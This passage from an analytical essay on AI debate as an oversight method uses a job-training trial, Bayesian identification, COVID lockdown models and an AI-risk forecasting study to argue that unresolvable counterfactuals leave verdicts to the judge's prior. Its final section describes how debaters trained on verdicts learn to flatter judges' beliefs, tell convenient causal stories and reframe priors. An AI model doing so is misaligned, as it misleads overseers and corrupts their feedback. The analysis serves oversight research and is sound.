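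Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kinds, with the stated assumptions, would fix it to a single value. The harmed share is not identified, but a Bayesian judge can still give a number for it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, because a prior whose probabilities add up to 1 always produces a posterior. But if the judge answers 0.52, a supervisor can't tell from the number alone whether it came from evidence or from the prior.

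*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) says it is more informative to treat identification as a matter of degree, a view it credits to Gustafson. A quantity is only weakly identifiable if its posterior depends crucially on its prior even in large samples. The review's example is the association between people's outcomes with and without a treatment. In the trial, h measures that association once the two employment rates are fixed.

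### When evidence seems to favour an untestable assumption

But Gustafson points out that a judge might be comparing broad theories, such as "this course harms nobody" and "this course may harm some people", rather than the precise models A and B. Each broad theory allows many different employment rates. If the judge thought the observed rates more likely under one theory than the other, the trial will shift the odds between them.

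His main example is an HIV survey with 787 blood samples. Of these, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no recorded result. If the missing results are like the others, about 6.9% of the people sampled have HIV. If all the missing samples were negative, the figure is 6.6%, and if all were positive, it is 11.2%. The survey cannot show whether the missing results are like the others.

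Gustafson nevertheless calculates a Bayes factor of 3.73 in favour of the assumption that they are. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two theories' likelihoods, each averaged over the possibilities that the theory allows. An analyst who began with even odds would then give the assumption a probability of 79%.

The survey could not test the assumption it appears to have supported. The factor depends only on how many results were missing. Gustafson gave each theory a prior that seemed neutral. For the theory without the assumption, he treated every division of people among four groups (tested or missing, and positive or negative) as equally probable, which makes it most likely that about half the results will be missing. For the theory with the assumption, he treated every proportion of missing results as equally probable. Fewer than 5% were missing, which counted against the theory without the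 assumption.

In large samples, if m is the missing share, the factor is:

1 / [6m(1 − m)]

If half the results had been missing, the factor would have been about 0.67, and the survey would have counted slightly against the assumption. If Gustafson had made every possible share of missing results equally likely under both theories and kept his other priors, the factor would have been exactly 1. The analyst would not have learned anything in any of these cases about whether the people with missing results were more likely to have HIV.

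Gustafson shows that this holds generally. With enough data, the factor becomes the ratio of the prior densities that the analyst gave to the observed pattern under the two theories. In another of his examples, researchers decide in advance how many people to sample with and without some background characteristic. Their data therefore cannot bear on an assumption about how common the characteristic is, and the ratio is 1 for every possible dataset. A third example concerns the assumption that the records of an outcome contain no errors. An analyst who starts at 50% may end up almost certain that the assumption is true, but no amount of data can bring the probability below about 42%.

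The job-training trial can produce a similar shift. If the course harms nobody, the employment rate with the course cannot be lower than the rate without it, which rules out half of all possible pairs of rates. Suppose a judge considers the remaining pairs equally probable under this no-harm theory, and all pairs equally probable under the theory that the course may harm people. The observed rates of 50% and 30% are then twice as probable under the no-harm theory, so the Bayes factor is 2. A judge who started at even odds would now give the no-harm theory a probability of two thirds.

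A second judge also starts at even odds but defines neutrality differently. Under the theory that allows harm, this judge considers every combination of the four group sizes equally probable, as Gustafson did with the HIV survey. Rates of 50% and 30% are compatible with more combinations than extreme rates are, so the observed result is less surprising under that theory, and the factor drops from 2 to 1.11. If both judges spread their belief about h evenly where harm is possible, the first arrives at a probability of necessity of exactly 0.5 and cannot decide between the debaters, while the second arrives at 0.54 and rules for Alice.

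Florens and Simoni make the same point in general terms, that data can change beliefs about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. Someone might reasonably believe, for instance, that courses that harm many people rarely raise employment by 20 points. But checking this would require sorting past courses by how many people they harmed, and trials of those courses would not show that either. In the terms used earlier, the harmed share is unresolvable, while the HIV assumption is only unresolved, because someone could trace the 36 people and test them again.

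### The judge as an oracle

Theorists have proved that honest debaters can win under well-defined conditions, but these proofs all assume a judge whose answers to certain questions count as correct. They therefore don't remove the outcome's dependence on the judge's prior.

For its proof about PSPACE, *AI safety via debate* replaces the human with a function that takes a statement and returns true or false. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, which already has a right answer, one can choose a judge for whom perfect play gives that answer. For the debate about primes, that judge can test a single number for primality.

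In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science means something that answers any question in one step by unspecified means. Their oracle also covers other outside feedback, such as search results or camera observations. In one example, a language model drafts a legal contract too long for anyone to check in full, and human judgement defines whether the contract is correct. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, two competing debaters can settle this with a fixed number of calls to the oracle, however long the contract is. A person would then read only a few sentences to reach the verdict that extensive reflection on the whole document would have produced.

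Later work makes debate more practical without changing what the oracle does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large piece of software that narrows to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. In that paper, everyone knows the function in advance and the debaters argue about its value. The paper lists using human value judgements as an open problem.

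Alice and Bob could follow the same procedure. They would agree on the trial's two employment rates, the arithmetic, and the formula 0.4 + 2h. They would still disagree about whether to expect h to be above or below 5%. The argument ends there, where the protocol consults the oracle and the judge answers from his or her prior. Alice wins if the judge gives Model A a probability of 0.8, and Bob wins if the judge gives it 0.9. The proofs hold in both cases because they guarantee that the verdict agrees with the oracle.

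*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* states this formally. It calls a judge valid if every question has exactly one answer that a debater can defend to that judge against all replies. Each valid judge therefore determines one complete set of answers, which the paper treats as the truth that the debaters have to learn. Replacing one of our two judges with the other would change what counts as the truth about the woman.

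The paper also considers a judge who sometimes gives wrong verdicts. On some problems, debaters with a perfect judge would make only d mistakes in total, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k corrupted ones, the total can stay much closer to k. A few wrong verdicts about counterfactuals might therefore do considerable damage in training, although nobody could tell which ones were wrong.

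*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who make mistakes when carrying out checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly, and both rates must be supplied for each application. For arithmetic, a developer can estimate them by planting errors and counting how many of the errors people catch. A developer can't do this for the harmed share, because nobody knows its true value.

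A debate about published research has the same structure. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that two thirds of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Everyone has agreed beforehand to accept the assumption if most of the papers support it. If most don't, Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her two thirds. Each time Bob checks one of her papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error, so a few checks are usually enough to catch her.

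This would be a very good way to find out whether most papers on job training support the assumption that such courses harm nobody, but it would not show whether the papers give good evidence for that assumption. If they report trials like the agency's, none of them can distinguish Model A from Model B, and adding more such papers would not help. The rule that a majority is enough was agreed on before the debate began.

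### Whether other methods do any better

A defender of debate could object that every method of inquiry has this limit. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to Bayesian methods for causal questions, explains that all causal inference requires assumptions linking what would happen under each treatment to the recorded data. Courts have the same difficulty. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) ends with sympathy for a judge who has to decide a case on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8.

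The objection is correct about the limit. A statistician, a jury or a single AI adviser would face the same likelihood ratio of 1, so the woman's case gives no reason to prefer consultancy to debate. More computing power would not help either, because a debater who could solve every problem in PSPACE would still calculate a range from 0.4 to 1. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts they have learned about the world. Such facts could narrow the range, but then the judge would be deciding on more evidence than the trial provides.

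However, the objection treats all assumptions alike. The estimate of the course's average effect assumes that the trial's two groups were comparable, and the agency made this true by assigning people with a coin toss. It has no similar way to make the harmed share zero, or to find out what it is.

Methods also differ in how they report uncertainty. A statistician can report the whole range, but a debate has to produce a winner. Alice wins whether the judge gives her answer a probability of 0.52 or 0.99, and if she is a model in training, she receives the same reward in both cases. Developers could instead set her reward equal to the judge's probability, so that she would receive 0.52 from one of our judges and 0.46 from the other. The rewards from the two judges would then differ less, but both would still come from the judges' priors.

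### Whether a good prior is knowledge

A more serious objection is that the word "prior" makes these beliefs sound arbitrary. An experienced caseworker may have good reasons to think that short courses almost never cause anyone to lose out on a job, and a verdict based on that belief may be better than one that ignores it. Liao and Simoni list historical data, earlier surveys and experience among the legitimate sources of a prior.

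Gustafson's calculations support this up to a point. In the HIV example, he compares an analyst who gives even odds to the assumption about missing results with one who doesn't consider it at all. The first analyst's typical error is 16% smaller across a range of cases where the assumption is true half the time, but 12% larger across cases where it is never true. Both effects are larger in the example about errors in the records, where giving even odds reduces the typical error by 25% when those odds are justified and increases it by 45% when they are not. These results assume unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove either effect.

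A well-founded prior can therefore make a judge considerably more accurate. But in these examples the analyst can often learn little from the data about whether the prior is well founded, and nothing in the case of Models A and B. A caseworker's record of successful predictions would not help either, because the two models make the same forecasts.

The source of the belief matters. If the caseworker has seen people turn down interviews to attend class, or knows that the classes meet only in the evening, that is evidence about harm. A debater can present it, and a judge who had never thought about it can take it into account. Some expertise is harder to put into words, and a judge may be right to trust a feeling that comes from years of placing people in work. Another judge with just as much experience may have a slightly different feeling. If one gives Model A a probability of 0.8 and the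 other 0.9, they will reach opposite verdicts about the woman, and it would be hard to argue that either was unreasonable.

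## How far shared evidence and cruxes can settle the dispute

The best reply to the thesis is that many counterfactuals seem unresolvable only because nobody has yet had enough reason to look for the evidence. The two judges reached opposite verdicts about the woman because they knew only the trial's two employment rates. A real dispute usually has more evidence to find, since an agency that runs a trial also records people's ages, schooling and work histories. A losing debater has a strong motive to search those records, and both debaters could gain from doing so here because Alice loses before one judge and Bob before the other.

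### What a work history adds

Suppose Alice finds that half of the people in the trial had held a job before and half had not, and that the programme affected them very differently. These are the shares who found work:

| | With the programme | Without the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 90% | 10% |
| No work experience | 10% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 30% |

The averages are the same as before, so Alice isn't disputing anything the judges had accepted. But among experienced people, 90 in every 100 found work with the programme and only 10 in every 100 without it. Even if all of those 10 would also have found work with the programme, the other 80 must have found work because of it. The probability of necessity for an experienced participant is therefore at least 80/90, or 0.889. If the woman had worked before, both judges should now rule for Alice.

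The table also refutes Model A, in which the programme harms nobody. If that were true, no group could do worse with the programme than without it. Among people with no experience, the employment rate is 40 percentage points lower with the programme, so it harms at least 40% of them, which is 20% of everyone. In a trial with thousands of participants, a gap that wide is not due to chance. The judge who gave Model A a probability of 0.9 now has to lower it to close to zero. Model B, in which the programme harms 30% of people, is still possible because the table is consistent with any figure from 20% to 30%.

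This is consistent with the earlier likelihood ratio of 1 between the models, which applied to records that listed only who took the course and who found work. Two models can make the same predictions about those two variables but different predictions once a third is included. The causal hierarchy theorem also concerns models of a fixed set of variables, so measuring another variable may answer a question that no experiment on the original ones could.

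If the woman had never worked before, Alice's discovery makes the dispute harder to settle. Of every 100 inexperienced people who take the course, 10 find work, and the course might have made the difference for all of them or for none. The probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, a wider range than the 0.4 to 1 the judges started with. Assuming that a person's prospects with the course are independent of their prospects without it makes the probability exactly one half, which doesn't settle the dispute either, so the verdict still depends on the judge's prior.

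However, such cases are rare in this trial. Of every 50 participants who take the course and find work, 45 have experience and 5 do not. Alice's evidence therefore settles 45 of every 50 cases, and the thesis is right only about the other 5.

Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, give the general method. They divide people into groups by some recorded trait, calculate the bounds within each group, and combine the results. For a randomised trial, their bounds on the probability of necessity across all participants come to:

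lower bound = Σ P(s) × max[0, P(y | x, s) − P(y | x′, s)] / P(y | x)

upper bound = Σ P(s) × min[P(y | x, s), P(y′ | x′, s)] / P(y | x)

Here s stands for a group, P(s) is its share of the population, and Σ is the sum over the groups. In the example, the lower bound is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.8 and the upper bound is 1. So even a judge who knows nothing about the woman's own work history can put the probability between 0.8 and 1. Kuroki and Cai point out that the trait doesn't have to influence who takes the treatment. A debater can therefore use any trait that predicts the outcome.

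Real courses seldom harm one group so badly. In a more ordinary trial with the same averages, experienced people might find work 65% of the time with the course, inexperienced people 35% of the time, and both groups 30% of the time without it. Neither group does worse with the course, so Model A still fits the data, and the range for all participants is still 0.4 to 1. But an experienced participant's probability is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, which is enough for Alice to win. For an inexperienced participant, the range is 0.14 to 1.

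### How the other debater can answer

Bob's best response is to divide the experienced group again. Suppose he finds that one in ten of them had a former employer who was calling back old staff, and that all of these people found work with or without the course. Of the other 90 in every 100, 80 found work with the course and none without it. The probability of necessity is then exactly 0 for the people whose old employers were rehiring, because the course made no difference to them, and exactly 1 for the rest of the experienced group, because none of them found work without it.

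If the woman's old employer was one of these, Bob wins. Alice's figure of 0.889 was correct for experienced people in general, but it didn't apply to this woman. Neither judge's prior affects the verdict. This is also a reason to prefer debate to consultancy, because a single adviser whom the developers had told to argue Alice's side would have had no motive to mention the old employer.

A range narrows to a single value only when everyone in a group has the same outcome in at least one arm of the trial. In Bob's remaining group, nobody found work without the course, so everyone who found work with it owed the job to the course. Few recorded traits predict employment that well. Each division also leaves fewer people to compare. A trial of 2,000 people would include about 50 who took the course, had experience and had an old employer who was hiring again.

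A debater can also find a pattern that isn't real. If Alice tries twenty ways of dividing the participants and none of them matters, about one will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Debate should be good at exposing this kind of error, because Bob can ask how many ways she tried or check her pattern against another town's records.

Surveys of people who chose for themselves can also narrow a range, as in Mr A's lawsuit. In an invented example that uses Tian and Pearl's bounds, 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people in a trial escape infection, so the vaccine could be making the difference for between 5% and 52% of the population. A survey of 1,500 people who were free to choose narrows this to between 33% and 41%. Such a survey is not always worth doing. In a companion example about a discount on hybrid cars, the trial's figures imply that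 the expected gain from a survey is only one percentage point on the lower bound.

### How to find a crux

Since debaters and judges have limited time, they need to know which facts are worth checking. Someone looking for a crux can ask the judge for three probabilities: how likely a narrower claim is, how likely the main claim would be if the narrower one were true, and how likely it would be if the narrower one were false. If C is the narrower claim and U the main one, the answers have to fit together:

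P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

For example, U might be that the woman would have been unemployed without the course, and C that the firm that hired her has also hired people without the certificate. Our two judges might answer as follows:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the firm has hired people without the certificate | 40% | 40% |
| Probability that Alice is right if it has | 25% | 25% |
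| Probability that Alice is right if it has not | 70% | 60% |
| Probability that Alice is right, before anyone checks | 52% | 46% |

The judges disagree now, but they will agree once someone checks the firm's records. Both will rule for Bob if the firm has hired people without the certificate, and for Alice if it hasn't.

Their probabilities may not move closer together. The gap, now six percentage points, will disappear if the firm has hired people without the certificate and grow to ten points if it hasn't, so the expected gap is still six points. In general, two people who give a crux the same probability should not expect its answer to narrow the gap on average. The crux can still help a debate, which has to produce a verdict but not a shared probability.

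This procedure still depends on the judges' causal beliefs. The firm's records show whom it has hired, but the 25%, 60% and 70% in the table come from what the judges believe about hiring. A judge who was sure that the woman would have found a job at another firm would not change their mind, whatever the records showed.

### Cruxes that are counterfactuals themselves

Evidence can answer some cruxes directly. Others ask again what would have happened:

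| Records or a trial can answer | Still asks what would have happened |
|---|---|
| Has the firm hired anyone without the certificate? | Would it have hired her without one? |
| How many jobs did she apply for before the course? | Would she have kept applying? |
| Do people with her work history do better with the course? | How many of those who found work would have found it anyway? |

The questions in each row are easy to confuse. If the firm's records show that 3 of its last 20 recruits had no certificate, Alice and Bob can agree on the figure and still disagree about whether the woman would have been an exception. They can then look for a narrower crux, such as whether those three had skills she lacked. They continue until the remaining disagreement is too small to change the verdict, or until they reach a question that the judge can answer only with an opinion.

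Bob's search for the old employer ended the first way, and the judges' disagreement about Models A and B ended the second way when they had only the trial's averages. Their crux was whether the course harms more than 5% of people, which is a counterfactual about everyone in the trial.

### The dispute over European lockdowns

A dispute about the COVID-19 pandemic contained both kinds of crux. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (*Nature*, June 2020), Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues estimated that government measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by 4 May 2020, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

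The researchers used recorded deaths to estimate how many people had caught the disease earlier, assuming a fatality rate and a delay of several weeks between infection and death. From this they estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model allowed this number to change only when a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools, banning public events or ordering a lockdown. The number started at about 3.8 on average and had fallen to about 0.66 by early May. To calculate how many people would have died without the measures, they kept the number at its starting value and ran the model again.

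Researchers could check several parts of this against data. The model implied that between 3.2% and 4.0% of the population had caught the virus. Antibody surveys can measure this, and a large one in Spain agreed closely with the model's estimate for that country. Other teams estimated the reproduction number at 0.67 in France, using hospital records, and 0.76 in Germany, using reported cases, close to the 0.68 and 0.71 that Flaxman and colleagues had. A debater who claimed that the epidemic was still growing in early May would have lost quickly.

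The second dispute was about which measures had worked. Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81% reduction in transmission to lockdown and said they could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments had introduced them so close together. Critics reran the published code and argued that the data were not enough to isolate the effect of lockdown either. They pointed to Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. According to the model, banning public events reduced transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

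The critics traced this to a modelling choice. The model assumed that each measure had the same effect in every country, except for the last measure each country introduced, whose effect could differ by country. Transmission fell in Sweden without a lockdown, so the model attributed the fall to whichever measure came last. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the estimated effect shifted to that one. Which measure came last depended on small decisions, such as whether to date Sweden's ban on public events from 12 March, when it prohibited gatherings of more than 500 people, or from 29 March, when it lowered the limit to 50. Other critics compared three models developed by Imperial College researchers and found that conclusions about the measures depended heavily on the model used.

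In principle, more data could settle this. The first group of critics accepted that the measures together had reduced the spread of the virus, and expected that researchers might be able to separate each measure's effect as governments lifted some and reintroduced others. The crux was still unresolved in 2020, and the debaters would have been right to tell a judge then to wait.

The figure of 3.1 million also depended on how people would have behaved if governments had done nothing. The calculation held the reproduction number at its starting value, which assumed that people would have carried on as normal while millions died. Flaxman and colleagues said this was unrealistic and overestimated deaths in that respect, because people would have become more careful. They described the scenario as illustrative. They also said the calculation underestimated deaths in another respect, because it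 left out the extra deaths that would occur once hospitals were full. Imperial College London's announcement, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, was less guarded and quoted Flaxman as saying that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives.

Two debaters could accept every recorded death in Europe and still reach very different estimates of lives saved if they make different assumptions about behaviour. In the standard textbook epidemic model, if each infected person initially infects 3.8 others and nobody changes how they live, about 98% of the population eventually catches the disease. If people's own caution reduces the 3.8 to 1.5, about 58% do, and if it reduces it to 1.1, about 18% do.

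*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to data from the United States. It found that people changed their behaviour voluntarily at the same time as governments acted, and that methods without a comparison group tended to attribute the effects of both changes to the government. This should lead a judge to lower the estimate of 3.1 million. But the American data do not show how cautious Italians or Belgians would have become in April 2020 if weekly deaths had kept rising and there had been no orders to stay at home, so the judge has to estimate that from a general view of how people respond to danger.

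Unlike the woman's counterfactual, this one could in principle be resolved, because the number of lives saved is a difference between two totals, which a trial can estimate. Randomly assigning lockdowns to many similar countries would have answered much of the question. The available data were much worse, as *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (2024) explains, because governments acted in response to rising cases, combined measures in many different ways, and could not have randomly assigned individuals to most of them.

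Researchers could have gathered some of the missing evidence, however. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) reports that by April 2022 researchers had registered 3,571 trials of drugs for COVID-19 and only 35 of non-drug measures. Debaters can find existing evidence and point out which trial would be worth running, but they can't supply its results.

### A test of crux-finding on AI risk

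*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful measurement of how much cruxes can achieve, in this case in a dispute about the future. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

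The 22 participants formed two equal groups. The sceptics were two experts in relevant fields and nine superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other, and some readers suspected that the two sides had not understood each other's arguments or spent long enough on them.

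They had eight weeks for the new project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum, and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position before they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, most about events that would or would not happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen, according to each participant's forecasts.

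Views moved very little. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4 came out.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, though they acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer.

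The best crux was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one point on average, or about 5%.

This pair's estimates show why the effect is so small. The sceptic, at 0.20%, would go up to 0.22% if the evaluator found these abilities and down to 0.196% if it didn't. The concerned participant, at 22.9%, would go up to 30.5% or down to 19.4%. Finding the abilities would therefore widen the gap from about 23 points to about 30. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluator doesn't find them and the concerned participant worries less, but that would still leave a gap of about 19 points.

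Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a much better crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Once 2030 arrives, they will nearly agree. This works because they disagree about how likely that growth is, with the first person putting it at 1% and the second at 44%. The real participants had no question like this. They disagreed about how to interpret events as well as which events to expect.

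Some answers would even have driven the two groups further apart. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to about 32% if it didn't, while the median sceptic's would not change either way. Both groups thought it unlikely, with medians of 20% and 3%, so the gap would most probably widen. For each group, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds.

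A low starting estimate also limits how likely a person can expect a large increase to be. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to its later rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics did name events that would alarm them, such as AI systems killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. That would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave it only a 0.25% chance.

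The remaining disagreement looked very much like a difference in priors. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with many steps. These beliefs affect how a person interprets almost any new event, so no single event can settle which is better.

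The project did show that much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

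### What the results mean for debate

The 5% figure is for one question at a time. The organisers did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect of all the cruxes could be larger. They also chose participants for their strong disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that such people are unlikely to have a single question that would bring them together, because they would probably disagree less already if they had one.

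An AI debate also has a judge who is not one of the debaters, whereas the participants in the project judged their own dispute. Someone who has defended a position for years may be harder to persuade than a judge who is new to it. For a judge who starts near the middle, like our two, a small change in belief may be enough to change the verdict. The project is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to find a strong crux than about how often a judge would change sides.

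Opponents may do better when they can collect new data together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scientist said the studies had shown when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. Alice's table similarly shows that people who believe the training programme helps and people who believe it harms are each right about half of the participants.

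### Forecasts and counterfactuals

The participants' forecasts can eventually be checked. In the institute's earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. By the end of 2030, the institute will be able to score most of the crux questions in the same way. The scores won't settle how far people should trust the more accurate group about 2100, but they will give people a track record to consider.

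A conditional forecast also differs from a claim about what the condition would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if a given event happened, and most of them took the event as a sign of what else would be true in such a world. For instance, someone might think that new AI regulations would make a catastrophe less likely, yet be more worried on learning that a government had passed them, because it probably did so in response to alarming developments. In Pearl's terms, the participants were answering a question about seeing rather than doing. A judge who learns that the firm rarely hires people without certificates can confuse this association with the effect of the woman's certificate.

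No one will ever be able to check what would have happened to the woman without the course. But Alice and Bob could forecast how the next group of experienced job-seekers will do with and without it, and the agency could test their forecasts with another trial. If the rates of finding work were again 90% and 10%, the judge could be more confident that the probability of necessity for people like her is at least 0.889. The trial still would not show whether she was one of the few who would have found work anyway.

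## Why debaters may learn to match the judge's causal beliefs

Debaters have a reason to search for evidence only if it helps them win. Sometimes there is no evidence left to find, or it would take too long to explain. The judge's prior beliefs then determine the winner, and a debater trained on verdicts can get more reward by predicting those beliefs than by working out what would have happened.

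### What the reward teaches

Suppose a developer trains a system on many cases like the woman's, in which the judge knows only the trial's two employment rates. Each debate asks whether a participant who took the course and found work would have been unemployed without it. Of the developer's 100 judges, 70 give Model A a probability of 0.9, so they put the probability of necessity at 0.46 and answer "no". The other 30 give Model A a probability of 0.8, so they put the probability of necessity at 0.52 and answer "yes".

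A debater who always argues for "no" wins 70% of these debates, and one who always argues for "yes" wins 30%. If Model A is true, "no" is the correct answer for 60% of the participants. If Model B is true, "no" is wrong for all of them, but it still wins 70% of the debates. The reward depends only on the verdicts, so the system learns to say "no" in either case.

A debater would quickly learn that the judges lean towards "no". If they answered "no" in just 70 of 100 debates, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin comes up heads 70 or more times in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts.

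If the system could tell the judges apart, it would win every debate by giving each judge the answer he or she already favours. In practice it might have only a clue, such as how a judge words the question. Following a clue that identifies either kind of judge correctly 90% of the time would raise the win rate from 70% to 90%. If the clue is right less than 70% of the time, the system does better by always saying "no".

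If the reward equals the probability the judge gives to the debater's answer, debaters still have a smaller incentive to argue for "no", even if Model B is true. Arguing for "no" would earn 0.522 on average and arguing for "yes" 0.478, so the advantage shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.04.

What debaters learn also depends on who chooses the answers they defend. The original proposal lets both debaters give the same answer. If they split the reward when they agree, each gets 0.5 by saying "no" when the other does too, and only 0.3 by saying "yes" alone. Both therefore say "no", and the judge never hears the case for "yes". If the developer assigns the answers instead, a debater who has to defend "yes" can win more often only by changing some judges' minds. But when the system answers users directly after training, it has to choose an answer itself, and "no" usually won during training.

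### Answers, stories and framing

The simplest way for a debater to match a judge's beliefs is to choose the answer the judge already favours, which leaves those beliefs unchanged. A developer can check for this by asking the system the same question with descriptions of different judges and seeing whether the answer changes.

A debater who is assigned an answer can still choose which causal story to tell. Suppose Alice has to argue for "yes" before a judge who gives Model A a probability of 0.9. She would be unwise to argue for anything as extreme as Model B, because the judge currently expects the course to harm 3% of people and she only needs to raise that estimate above 5%. She might say that one person in fifteen misses out on a job because of the course, since vacancies sometimes close while people are in class. This fits the trial's results and gives a probability of necessity of 0.53.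 The judge would only have to change their beliefs slightly to accept this story, so Alice has the same reason to tell it whether or not it is true.

Debaters can use framing to change the judge's prior without adding evidence. Of the two neutral starting points described earlier, Bob might recommend the one that favours the no-harm idea, which gave 0.475, and Alice the one that spreads belief evenly, which gave 0.7. A judge who hasn't thought about the matter could find either one reasonable. The verdict would then depend on which debater makes the suggestion sound more natural, not on the judge's original prior or any fact about the course.

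### A listener who chooses the best-fitting interpretation

Economists have modelled this kind of competition in two *American Economic Review* papers. In one, *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) consider a persuader who can't change the data but can offer an interpretation of it. An interpretation specifies how probable the data would have been in each possible state of the world. The listener has a prior about the state of the world but none about interpretations, and adopts whichever interpretation makes the data most probable.

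Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that listeners can't invent their own interpretations, don't distrust a persuader who has something to gain, and don't account for the persuader having chosen the interpretation after seeing the data. A debate judge should be warier than this. But they report that their main results change little if listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders, or if listeners average the interpretations they hear instead of picking one.

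Their main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor at first considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In the example, one success rate actually applies to all five startups, which gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investor's money says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That raises the forecast to 80%. The investor accepts this interpretation because two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 8.3% under it and only 1.7% under the true one. If the investor were willing to consider any interpretation, a persuader could raise the forecast to 99%.

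Persuaders do face a limit. An interpretation that makes the data unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change his or her mind, so a better fit means less movement. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove an exact relationship:

best possible fit = 1 / (largest factor by which any state's probability rises)

For example, an investor might think that 20% of actively managed funds are good and buy one only if the probability that it is good reaches 50%. A broker has to multiply the investor's probability by 2.5, so the broker's interpretation can make the fund's past returns at most 40% probable. The investor's own interpretation makes them 35% probable, so the broker's can fit slightly better. If the investor thought only 10% of funds were good, the broker would need a factor of 5, and the broker's interpretation could make the returns at most 20% probable. The investor's own interpretation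 would make them 30% probable, so no interpretation could persuade the investor to buy. Persuaders therefore do best with conclusions close to what the listener already believes.

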